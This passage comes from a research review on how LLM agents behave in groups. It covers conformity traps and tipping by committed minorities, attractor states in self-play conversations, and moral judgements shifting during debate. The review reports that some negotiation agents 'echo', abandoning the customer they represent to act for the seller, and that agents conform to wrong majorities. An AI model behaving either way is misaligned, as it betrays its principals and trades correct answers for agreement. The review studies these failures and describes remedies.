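For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met the condition for a trap. For two commercial models, the share was about 60 per cent (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and 30 per cent (OpenAI's GPT-5 mini). The smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B conformed less strongly, and fewer of their pairs met the condition.

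De Marzo and colleagues then tested the formula on simulated groups of agents. For each model they chose 20 pairs at random and ran ten simulations of each, starting with 95 per cent of the agents on the disfavoured side. The groups that stayed there were generally those within the formula's limit. This is good evidence that an agent's responses to a tally are enough to predict what the group will do, at least in this set-up.

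The S-shaped curve also appeared with five different wordings of the prompt, with groups of 20 to 500 agents, and at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.5. But the wording changed $\beta$ and $h$ enough to move some pairs across the limit. The percentages above therefore depend partly on how the researchers phrased the question and which pairs they chose. In larger groups, conformity stayed about the same or rose slightly while bias tended to fall, so larger groups may be somewhat easier to trap.

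### Why the group stays switched

A committed minority can move a group from one stable state to the other, as it could in the naming game. In the formula, committed agents change what the others see. Let $z$ be the number of committed agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, and let $s$ be 1 if they support A and −1 if they support B. The collective opinion on an agent's list is then

$$m_{\text{seen}} = \frac{m + zs}{1+z}$$

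in place of $m$. As $z$ grows, the stable state on the side opposed to the committed agents moves towards the unstable point. At a critical value of $z$, the tipping point, the two meet and disappear, and the ordinary agents go over to the other side.

When the committed agents leave, the original stable state exists again, but the group is no longer near it. The ordinary agents now see one another supporting the new opinion, which is enough to make them keep it. The agents have no memory, so the group's past affects it only through their current opinions. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and it also occurs in magnets, which stay magnetised after the external field is removed.

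In the example with $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, the equations predict that a group of 50 ordinary agents tips from A to B when about 15 agents committed to B join it. The group would stay with B after those 15 left, so an operator could not repair it just by removing them. Bringing it back would take about six agents committed to A, fewer than 15 because the members' own bias favors A. Between these two thresholds, the same agents under the same pressure can hold either opinion, depending on what happened earlier.

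De Marzo and colleagues observed both outcomes in live Gemma populations. The group kept its new opinion after the committed agents left when the opinions were the gender pair, but returned to its original opinion when they were renewable energy and a non-renewable alternative, even though the committed agents had outnumbered the ordinary ones by more than four to one. Across models and opinion pairs, the measured tipping points were close to the predicted ones on average, with considerable scatter.

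### What "misaligned" means in this experiment

De Marzo and colleagues call a group collectively misaligned when it supports the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start, such as a group that leans towards pizza but ends up supporting pasta. This definition is close to the member yardstick, which compares a group with its members' preferences before any contact. The two are not identical, because $h$ comes from agents that are looking at a list of other agents' opinions.

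The definition doesn't refer to human values, and neither did Flint and colleagues' use of the term for the naming game. De Marzo and colleagues nevertheless write that a tipped population would systematically deviate from human values, which follows only if the agents' bias matched those values. People disagree about which answer is right on the gender pair, and if a model's bias were harmful, conformity could equally keep its population on the better answer.

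The agents also had little basis for resisting a majority. They did not remember supporting either opinion, and the prompt did not tell them which one they currently held, so an agent could switch sides without knowing it. The only information in the prompt was the two opinion labels, with no arguments for either, and the tally. A model might reasonably take the tally as a hint about the expected answer. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the Gemini and Qwen models and set it to the minimum for GPT-5 mini.

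### Newer models and reasoning

Much more recent models still conform. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested two models each from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and recent Gemini generations, and left every setting except temperature at its default. They first asked each model 100 times to fill in a blank in a sentence. Then they offered it a choice between two words, along with two fillers, and told it that up to ten other participants had all picked whichever of the two it had chosen less often on its own.

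The effect depended on how acceptable the majority's word already was. If the model sometimes used the word unprompted, ten participants raised the rate at which it chose that word by 49 percentage points on average. The increase was 30 points for words it had never used but that were close in meaning to its favourite, and about zero for words far in meaning from its favourite.

This fits the idea that a majority can override a weak preference but not a strong one. The effect of group size fits less well. Five participants had clearly more influence than one, and ten had about as much as five, but the formula uses only the share of agents on each side, so it would treat all three unanimous groups alike. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also tested single models facing invented participants, so their results show that the newest models still respond to a majority, but not that a population of them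 would stay trapped.

De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models become more capable. In the three model families where they compared two sizes, the larger model usually conformed more, but the difference was large in only one family. The newer results do not show a simple trend. With ten participants and words that the model already used, the average increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The increase was smaller for the newer Gemini 4 Argon than for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

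Reasoning reduces conformity, at least on questions with a right answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 open-weight models questions about perception, knowledge and logic, and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched from their own answer to the peers' in 13.3 per cent of trials when they replied directly, and in 6.7 per cent when they reasoned first. Reasoning may help less on matters of opinion, where there is no mistake for the model to find.

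The same experiments suggest that conformity depends on who the majority is. Without reasoning, the conformity rate rose from 13.3 to 17.4 per cent when the prompt described both the model and its peers as AI assistants in a study that also included humans. It fell to 4.2 per cent when the prompt put the model in "Group Blue" and its peers in "Group Green", although the groups were arbitrary.

In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent, but allies did not help the models in the same way. A correct ally from the majority's own group made no clear difference. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally did not, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. Reasoning removed most of these effects, but adding one dissenting agent to a group may not free the others to disagree.

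### Groups whose members give reasons

Real agents usually exchange more than a tally. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents, that discussed mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise and sent messages stating its position and one reason for it. Some connections between agents were friendly and others unfriendly.

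The researchers fitted a rule from the same family as De Marzo and colleagues' formula. It adds up the positions of an agent's contacts, weighted by type of connection, and adds a term for the agent's own leaning. Although the rule ignores the content of the messages, it predicted agents' next opinions with 75 to 86 per cent accuracy, on a scale where predicting that no agent ever changes its opinion would score 50. It worked about as well for a mixed group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

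In these groups, too, conformity was strong enough to push agents towards firm positions, but the initial majority sometimes dissolved or changed sides. This happened most often with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, in 11 to 12 per cent of groups. On the mathematics problems, groups switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

El and colleagues attribute this improvement to agents with the correct answer, who seemed to influence their contacts more. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, reanalysed their data and found that correct and incorrect messages had about the same influence in all four models, and that the difference came from the agents' own leanings. If this is right, the groups improved because many members already leaned towards the right answer, not because reasons weakened the majority's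 influence.

Fukushima also ran groups of 32 agents that judged factual claims, with each agent reading only some of the others' messages. Measurements on single Llama 3.1 8B agents implied that a wrong consensus would become impossible once agents read fewer than about 6.4 of the 31 other messages on average, but this prediction failed. Even when three quarters of the agents started with the correct answer, the correct side won only 28 to 45 per cent of runs.

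The error came from the bias term. The Llama agents tended to accept claims, true or false, and the claims in the group experiment had less favourable biases than the average used for the prediction. Using each claim's own bias in the equations reproduced the results without changing the message weights. In groups running Qwen3 8B, a model of about the same size, some claims had two stable outcomes, with tipping points where the theory predicted. This is the closest independent support for the trap in groups that exchange messages, but it comes from a small model making snap judgements.

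Instructions can also produce conformity that agents might not show otherwise. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), four fifths of the agents in each discussion privately opposed a policy, and their prompt told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". With GPT-4o-mini, the conformity rate stayed between 55 and 65 per cent in groups of 10 to 40 agents. Conformity is expected when agents are told to fit in, but developers who ask their agents to be agreeable team members may unintentionally give them a similar instruction. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that conformity also arose with "non-trivial frequency" in tasks closer to real deployments, such as shared decisions and work passed between agents.

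### Networks and mixed groups

Most agents in a large system will never see what all the others believe. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) placed 30 agents on a network where each saw only its neighbours, and had them decide whether to believe claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. They gradually added agents that always believed a given claim, then removed them. Once the group had reached a consensus, it kept believing the claim even after all the permanent believers had been removed. Implausible claims took more pressure to establish, but the group kept believing those as well.

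Part of this persistence has a different source from the one in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment. When an agent already believed the claim, Banerjee and Moghaddas told it so and asked whether to maintain or abandon the belief. Agents nearly always maintained it. Knowing its own position can make an agent hold a false belief more firmly, and presumably a true one too. Agents prompted to be highly sceptical and independent never adopted a claim, however many peers endorsed it. The models were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

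When agents see fewer neighbours, bias can matter much more than conformity. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) arranged agents on a grid where each saw four neighbours and answered yes or no. The groups often reached near-unanimity, but mostly because all the agents preferred the same word. In the most conformist case, a Llama 3.1 8B population at the lowest temperature, four unanimous neighbours influenced an agent only about half as much as its own preference did. It would be hard for majority pressure to hold a group like this against its members' preference. The group's agreement would also be poor evidence that its answer is right, since fifty copies of a model with the same bias provide little more evidence than one copy.

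The pattern of connections can also preserve disagreement. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), pairs of neighbouring agents argued about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. When agents were connected mainly to others who shared their starting opinion, separate camps could survive. More connections between the camps made convergence easier, although the results differed considerably between the two models tested.

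Mixing models seems to weaken conformity's effect on the group. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used a similar equation to study how debating agents turn a slight bias into a strong consensus. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 reached a weaker consensus than groups of three identical models. Each model's S-shaped curve has its own midpoint and steepness, and averaging these curves gives a flatter one, much as lowering $\beta$ would. Showing each agent fewer of the others' answers also weakened the consensus, as did raising the temperature. De Marzo and colleagues saw little effect of temperature, but they didn't test any above 0.5.

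Okawa's groups moved in the direction of their members' bias, whereas a trapped group is held against it. Weaker conformity should help in both cases. De Marzo and colleagues found that their nine models' biases mostly pointed the same way across the opinion pairs. Mixing such models in one group should make it harder to hold the group against its members' preference, but would do less to counter a preference they all share.

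## Where unguided conversations between models end up

The agents in the previous experiments had to settle on a letter or an opinion. Researchers have also connected two models and given them little or nothing to do. The software sends one model a short opening such as "You have complete freedom", then passes replies back and forth between the two for dozens of messages without human involvement. Many of these conversations drift into a topic, style or pattern and stay there. Researchers call this an attractor state. The term comes from mathematics, where a system moves towards an attractor from many starting points. Researchers use it more loosely here, since they can't tell from thirty turns whether a conversation would stay in that state permanently. In self-play, both sides run on the same model, and in mixed-play they run on different ones.

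### The spiritual drift of Claude Opus 4

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report of test results published with the model in May 2025. In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, two copies of the model soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had moved to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

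Some later accounts apply the figure of 90 per cent or more to the whole progression, but Anthropic reports it only for the talk of consciousness and existence.

The drift occurred even in automated safety tests that gave Claude a specific task or role, where about 13 per cent of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by planning a darknet network but ended up writing verses about a gateless gate.

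When the two copies could end their conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language began. That language therefore appeared mostly when the software kept prompting them for another message.

### How endings differ between models

Conversations between later Claude models end differently. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 self-play conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 per cent of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.1 ended 32 per cent of its conversations in spiritual bliss, which Anthropic describes as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory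 emoji. No model from the 4.5 generation onwards ended a conversation that way. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended by sending single emoji back and forth.

Mythos Preview usually remained coherent, but 55 per cent of its conversations ended in a circular discussion of why they could not end. In one, a copy promised to let the other have the last word, and the other accepted with thanks, but the first then sent a turtle emoji. Such loops are hard to avoid in this set-up because the software treats even a message declining to reply as a reply and passes it on.

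*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, November 2026) found more of the spiritual pattern. The researchers ran five 60-message self-play conversations with each of seven models. The prompt described both sides as AI agents with complete freedom to explore, and the conversation opened with "Hello!". A model judge then assigned each transcript to one of six phases that the researchers adapted from earlier work on the Claude pattern.

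| Phase | Typical content | Models whose published example ended here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initialization | Ordinary exchange of information | Grok 4.3 |
| 2. Metacognitive transition | Remarks about the conversation itself | |
| 3. Philosophical exploration | Consciousness, reality, meaning | |
| 4. Gratitude emergence | Thanks, emotional language, frequent use of "we" | GPT-4.1 nano |
| 5. Spiritual or meditative convergence | Unity, emptiness and boundlessness in poetic language | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B |
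| 6. Symbolic compression | Very short, stylised messages, emoji, repeated words | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |

The four models in the last two rows reached phases 5 and 6 within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed in the earlier phases. In the published examples, two copies of Grok followed a lawsuit over a flood through many hearings, while GPT-4.1 nano moved from a poem to a creation myth and then to instructions for making a PDF.

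The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that spiritual bliss disappeared with the 4.5 generation. Different definitions probably explain much of the discrepancy. Sonnet 4.5's example conversation ended in short lines about peaceful silence, which fit the six-phase scale but lack the capitals and celebratory emoji in Anthropic's description. The prompts also differed. The scoring may also produce false positives, because the judge's instructions included a description of the "Spiritual Bliss Attractor" and the claim that conversations between AIs tend to converge there. Even so, quieter contemplative endings are still common in the transcripts, including those from other companies' models.

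Informal experiments from February 2026 found a wider range of endings. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures. When the opening prompt told them to talk about climbing, they stayed on the subject, but by the late turns they were analysing chains of failure as an engineer might. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast drifted into strings of invented cosmic jargon. When Grok talked with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two invented a colour and wrote a covenant in its honour before falling silent. The experiments used only a handful of conversations per model, so they show that these endings can happen but are weaker evidence of how often they do.

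Less is known about the strongest recent models. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their questionnaires to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 but did not have these models converse.

### Tracing a conversation as a path

Reading transcripts is slow, and readers may see what they expect to see. Ko and Geiping (2026) measured the drift instead in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. In their main experiment, pairs drawn from seven models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model told to support a statement and the other to oppose it.

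The researchers converted each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This makes each message a point in space and a conversation a path through those points. Messages on the same topic lie close together whoever wrote them, so the researchers subtracted the topic's average embedding from each message's embedding. The remaining differences mostly reflect how a message is written and argued.

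In self-play, the paths began close together and separated by model as the conversation went on. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the conversations, the paths ended in similar regions. The paths also separated by model when both participants had the neutral role of "discussant", so the assigned sides were not the cause.

To measure the separation, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Every model scored above 1, which they take as a sign of separate regions, but the score cannot fall below 1 even when two models have identical endpoints. For example, if both models have endpoints at −1 and 1 on a line, the spread is 1 and the average squared distance between the two sets is 2, so the score is 2. The repeated runs are better evidence of separate regions. Lopez-Sola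 and colleagues also found that endpoints clustered by model, with some overlap, when they applied the same method to conversations without a set topic.

The researchers subtracted the topic averages, so the study shows that a model's manner is recognisable across topics, but not that the model matters more than the topic. The opening message can greatly affect where a conversation goes. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the spiritual phases in all five conversations that opened with "Hello!", but in none of three that Lopez-Sola and colleagues opened with an arithmetic problem.

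### Which models pull the others

In mixed-play, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual endpoint:

$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B}-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the endpoints of models A and B in self-play, and $m_{A|B}$ is where A ends when it talks with B. The pull $\alpha_{A|B}$ is 0 if A has not moved in B's direction and 1 if it has moved the whole distance.

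GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest on average, with a pull of 0.67, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27. Claude Haiku 4.5 also pulled every partner more strongly than the partner pulled it, though only slightly for Qwen 3.5. On average, two models ended about 24 per cent closer together than their self-play endpoints were. They also moved sideways by roughly 0.8 of the distance between those endpoints, so a mixed conversation isn't simply a blend of two styles.

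Some of the measured pull may be chance, because a model that happened to end unusually far from its partner in self-play will tend to end closer the next time, whoever it talks to. The changes in style are easier to interpret. A model judge scored each message for several traits. On a scale from 0 to 1, Haiku averaged 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for the next highest model. Haiku's partners also made more such comments than they did in self-play, while the partners of GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite became more flattering.

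Adding one agent to a team may therefore change how the others write. Developers would miss this effect if they only tested each model with copies of itself.

### Agents that lose their role

Drift can do more harm when agents represent someone. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied agents that abandon their assigned role and take on their partner's. In one example, an agent negotiating for a hotel room on a customer's behalf began to talk like hotel staff partway through and proposed a package, which the hotel's own agent accepted.

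The researchers paired each of 22 versions of a customer agent with each of three seller agents, making 66 configurations, and ran more than 2,500 conversations. In most of them, the agents negotiated over hotel rooms, cars or business supplies. The researchers used a model to detect when an agent lost its role, and its judgments matched those of human annotators in 91 per cent of a sample of 150 conversations.

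Echoing rates ranged from 5 to 70 per cent, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had high rates in all three kinds of negotiation (64 to 73 per cent), while GPT-5 had low ones (2 to 10 per cent). GPT-4o echoed in 58 per cent of car sales but only 17 per cent of supply negotiations. Models typically changed role after seven or eight turns. Reasoning helped little. The average rate was 32.8 per cent with it and 37.7 per cent without it, and greater reasoning effort made no difference. The models date from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

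About 93 per cent of all conversations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only among those, so a developer who checked only whether a deal had been made would have missed every case. Judged by the agent's conduct, echoing is a clear failure, because the customer is paying for an agent that has started working for the other side.

Customer agents echoed more than sellers did. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training may prepare models better for business roles. If so, in some cases of echoing, customer agents may be returning to the familiar role of a helpful assistant, which resembles a hotel clerk's, rather than imitating their partner. An experiment in which neither side has a service role could distinguish these explanations.

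The researchers tried several remedies. Telling the agent that it represented only the customer's interests helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in at least 64 per cent of conversations. Refreshing the agents' roles partway through made the conversation disordered. The most effective change was to make agents reply in a form with two fields, one for their role and one for the message. This lowered the echoing rate to 9 per cent, probably because each agent had to write down whom it represented first. However, this test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, not Gemini 2.5, so the 9 per cent is not directly comparable with the overall averages.

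### Why conversations drift

In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview, Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish offered no settled explanation for the spiritual drift. One popular explanation is that small biases accumulate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), training for friendliness, compassion and curiosity made Claude "kind of a hippie", and this slight lean grows when Claude talks to a copy of itself, much as errors build up when an AI repeatedly recreates its own picture.

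A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose warmth is measured from 0 to 100, and a model's reply has 95 per cent of the warmth of the message it answers, plus 2 points. If a user always writes with a warmth of 10, the replies have a warmth of 11.5, a difference too small to notice. If two copies of the model answer each other, starting from a message with a warmth of 10, warmth reaches about 34 after 30 replies and eventually levels off at 40.

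If this model is paired with one that keeps only half the warmth of what it reads and adds none, the two settle at about 3.8 and 1.9. The second model would settle at 0 in self-play, so the first has moved 36 points from its self-play level and the second only 2. Differences in how closely models follow the last message could therefore produce the kind of uneven pull that Ko and Geiping measured, even if neither model is more persuasive.

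Accumulation does not explain why the models lean towards one subject rather than another, or why that lean changed between generations of Claude. Those differences presumably come from training. Accumulation also does not necessarily push opinions to extremes. When Ko and Geiping gave both sides a neutral role, the models' stances settled at different levels instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

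Trained agreeableness is a second explanation for the drift. Developers often train models on human ratings, which can reward agreeing with the user. Two agreeable models may keep matching and praising each other, and an agreeable customer agent may start siding with the seller. Agreeableness fits the gratitude phase well, but it can't be the whole cause of drift, because conversations with Grok 4.1, the least agreeable model in Ko and Geiping's study, also had a characteristic endpoint.

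The absence of a human probably matters too. A person would get bored, change the subject or point out that their booking agent was talking like a receptionist. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that human feedback normally keeps an agent in its role, but they did not test this, because they compared agents only with other agents. The calculation above suggests that any partner, human or not, could hold back the drift if its messages do not simply follow the model's own.

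Training text about AI may supply the subject matter. Stories and online discussions often depict machines wondering whether they are conscious, and agents on Moltbook also post about their own nature. A model talking to another AI may produce similar text. Newer models may also have been trained on text about the "spiritual bliss" reports. But telling a model that its partner is an AI is not enough to produce the pattern, since DeepSeek's arithmetic conversations used the same prompt about two AI agents and never became spiritual.

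### A value or a habit of style

The endpoint of an unguided conversation may not show what a model cares about. Anthropic writes in the Mythos Preview system card that it is unclear when such patterns amount to personalities rather than "trained stylistic tendencies". Values show most clearly when a model has to give something up, and a model with no other task gives up nothing by talking about unity.

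Much of the evidence points to style. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the messages of Grok agents on opposite sides became similar while their stances stayed far apart. Copies of Claude Opus 4 that could leave usually did so before reaching the spiritual phase, which suggests they were not steering towards it, although the option to leave may simply have prompted a polite goodbye. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, the model described the conversations as positive and worth continuing. This is weak evidence that it sought the spiritual phase, because a model can describe a state favourably without having steered towards it.

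Some effects go beyond style. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished conversations in models' prompts, then gave the models questionnaires and harmful requests. The models described the world as safer and better than before, and most of those that had often complied with harmful requests did so less. The improvement was larger after conversations that had reached the spiritual phases, but those conversations came largely from different models than the others did. A conversation about arithmetic also reduced DeepSeek's harmful answers, so the spiritual content may have contributed little.

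Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions of a survey about its worldview when its prompt contained no earlier conversation, and declined all 42 when it contained one. In one refusal, it said the conversation had established how uncertain it was about its own nature. The conversation's content affected this later decision, but only while the text was still in the prompt.

Better experiments could distinguish values from habits. Researchers could have a program rewrite each message in plain prose before the other model reads it. If the conversation still moved towards cosmic unity, the models would be doing more than copying each other's tone. Researchers could also let agents choose between continuing a favourite topic and earning points on another task, then raise the number of points until the agents switched. An agent that gave up many points to continue, and made similar choices in new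 settings with an empty memory, would be showing something closer to a value. If it switched for a single point, its return to the topic would look more like a habit.

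## What discussion does to the values agents express

Unlike the models in the previous section, agents debating a moral question have something to decide. Each message contains a judgement and the reasons for it, so researchers can follow which values the agents appeal to and whether these change after another agent objects.

### Debates about who is to blame

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used 1,000 disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask readers who was in the wrong. They chose the posts on which readers had disagreed most. The debaters were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or say that the post gave too little information to judge. The researchers instructed the models to put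 the correct verdict ahead of consensus.

In the simultaneous format, two models first answered independently. If their verdicts differed, each read the other's answer and replied again, for up to four rounds. In every pairing, at least half of the disputes ended in immediate agreement, and 9 to 17 per cent remained unresolved after the fourth round.

GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict, doing so in 3.1 per cent of its disputes with Claude and 0.6 per cent of those with Gemini. Claude changed its verdict in 28.2 per cent of its disputes with GPT-4.1, and Gemini did so in 41.2 per cent. Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts about equally often when they debated each other, in roughly a third of disputes.

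As a result, the final verdicts in GPT-4.1's debates closely resembled its first answers. In those first answers, GPT-4.1 blamed only the other party in 79 to 85 per cent of disputes, compared with 51 to 56 per cent for Claude and Gemini. A group can therefore take on the leanings of its least flexible member, whether or not that member has the better arguments.

Gemini's verdicts shifted under the debate prompt even before it read any other agent's. It blamed only the other party about 27 per cent of the time when it judged the disputes outside a debate, but 51 to 52 per cent of the time in its first answers under the debate prompt. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the prospect of a debate may not be the only cause. Either way, the result of comparing a group with its members tested alone depends on how researchers run the solo test.

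### Answering in turn

In the other format, the models answered one after another, and each could read the verdicts from earlier in the same round. GPT-4.1 now readily adopted other models' verdicts. Nearly 90 per cent of its debates with Claude ended in the first round when Claude answered first, but only about 40 per cent did when GPT-4.1 answered first. The two had agreed 66 per cent of the time when they answered independently, so reading GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree.

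Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates to separate two tendencies. Inertia is a language model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict, and conformity is its tendency to give a verdict that others have just given. The table shows how much each tendency multiplies the odds that a language model chooses a particular verdict.

| Model | If the model itself gave this verdict in the last round | For each agent that gave this verdict earlier in the same round |
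|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |

A factor of 9.2 raises the chance of one of two equally likely verdicts from 50 to 90 per cent. Both of GPT-4.1's factors are large, which may explain why it looked stubborn in one format and compliant in the other. In a simultaneous debate, the first verdict in its prompt is its own, and it keeps that verdict. When it answers second, the first verdict it sees is another agent's, and it tends to follow that one instead. Asking such a model for its verdict before showing it another agent's would therefore give a more independent second opinion.

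DeepSeek-V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1, but its odds of giving a particular verdict fell by about half if another model had already given that verdict in the same round. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict most often, in 45 per cent of disputes, but the changes often did not bring it closer to its opponent, and it failed to reach agreement in 28 to 31 per cent of disputes, more than any other model.

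When all three main models took turns, they reached consensus on virtually every dispute, but their verdict could depend on the speaking order. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, more than 70 per cent of debates ended with the models blaming only the other party. This effect disappeared when Claude answered second. Speaking order has no bearing on who was at fault, so a consensus that changes with it is poor evidence that the verdict is right.

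### A dispute about Disneyland

One of the published debates is about a 28-year-old British man who does not want to go to Disneyland in Florida and would rather keep his savings for a house. His girlfriend has told him that not going is a dealbreaker. Gemini answered first, then Claude, then GPT-4.1.

Gemini blamed the girlfriend because the man had no obligation to pay for a holiday he did not want. Claude blamed neither because the two had different priorities. After reading both answers, GPT-4.1 opened by agreeing with Claude.

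In the second round, Gemini kept its verdict and objected that the girlfriend was "holding the relationship hostage". In the third, it went from blaming one person to blaming both, because the man could have looked for a compromise. Neither of the other models had suggested this. In the fourth, Gemini blamed nobody and described this as "reverting", although it had never given that verdict before. Claude and GPT-4.1 never changed their verdicts.

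Gemini's reasons changed along with its verdict. Its first answer was about money, preferences and unreasonable demands, while its last answer credited both partners with being "honest and upfront", a point GPT-4.1 had raised in the first round. No new facts about the couple had come up between the two answers.

### Inherited values

To track such changes across thousands of messages, Sachdeva and van Nuenen selected 48 values, including personal autonomy, honest communication and family bonds, from a larger catalogue that other researchers had compiled from people's conversations with Claude. A model judge then labelled each message with up to five values that the agent used to decide who was at fault.

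The researchers measured the overlap between two messages by dividing the number of values they shared by the number of distinct values across both. Two messages with five values each, three of them shared, have an overlap of 3/7, or about 0.43. Depending on the pairing, overlap averaged 0.42 to 0.48 when two models agreed on a verdict and 0.27 to 0.32 when they disagreed. In debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini that began in disagreement, overlap rose from 0.27 to 0.42 if the models ended in agreement, but only from 0.23 to 0.27 if they never agreed.

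A model inherits a value if, after changing its verdict, it uses a value that its opponent used but that was missing from its own first answer. Claude and Gemini often inherited personal liberty values, such as respect for personal boundaries, from GPT-4.1. In the few cases where GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in a discussion with Claude, it most often inherited empathy and understanding.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat inherited values as a rough guide to which values are most convincing. But a model may mention a value only because it supports the new verdict. A model that now has to defend a man's refusal to go on holiday will probably mention his autonomy, whether or not an argument about autonomy changed its verdict. Researchers could check this by asking a model on its own to defend the same verdict and seeing which values it mentions. The labels are also rough, since a human and the model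 judge had an average overlap of only 0.53 when they labelled the same message.

These labels record the reasons a model gave in one dispute, which do not establish that it holds a value as a general priority. If the Disneyland debate had made Gemini more concerned with honesty, Gemini should also have shown that concern in later disputes. The study could not test this because each debate started afresh.

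### Whether groups accept more harm

Debate can also shift judgements when all the agents run on the same model. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit several others. In the solo condition, a single agent rated how acceptable the harmful act was, from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, then each gave a final rating in private.

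The groups gave more utilitarian ratings, meaning they put more weight on the best total outcome and less on rules against causing harm. In personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone to their death to save five people, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that kills one person and saves several. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 shifted most, while GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

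Groups of people also become more utilitarian, as the models do, but people might not accept the resulting conduct. Keshmirian and colleagues give the example of a group of medical agents that becomes more willing to sacrifice a patient for the greater good, despite a doctor's duty to do no harm.

The cause of the shift is unclear. Research cited in the paper attributes the human shift to greater sensitivity to consequences. Five of the six models became more accepting of harm as a means to an end. The paper also reports that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but its separate estimates for each model are mostly in the opposite direction.

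Some of the shift might come from longer deliberation rather than from contact with other agents, because the groups had six rounds of discussion while the solo agents only reflected and gave a rating. A solo agent that reread and revised its own answer six times would be a better control.

A gap between group and solo answers could also come from differences in how the prompts are worded. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) re-examined a finding that GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers to the switch dilemma. The rate was low because the question "Should I...?" triggered refusals. When the prompt asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models tested tended to give utilitarian answers.

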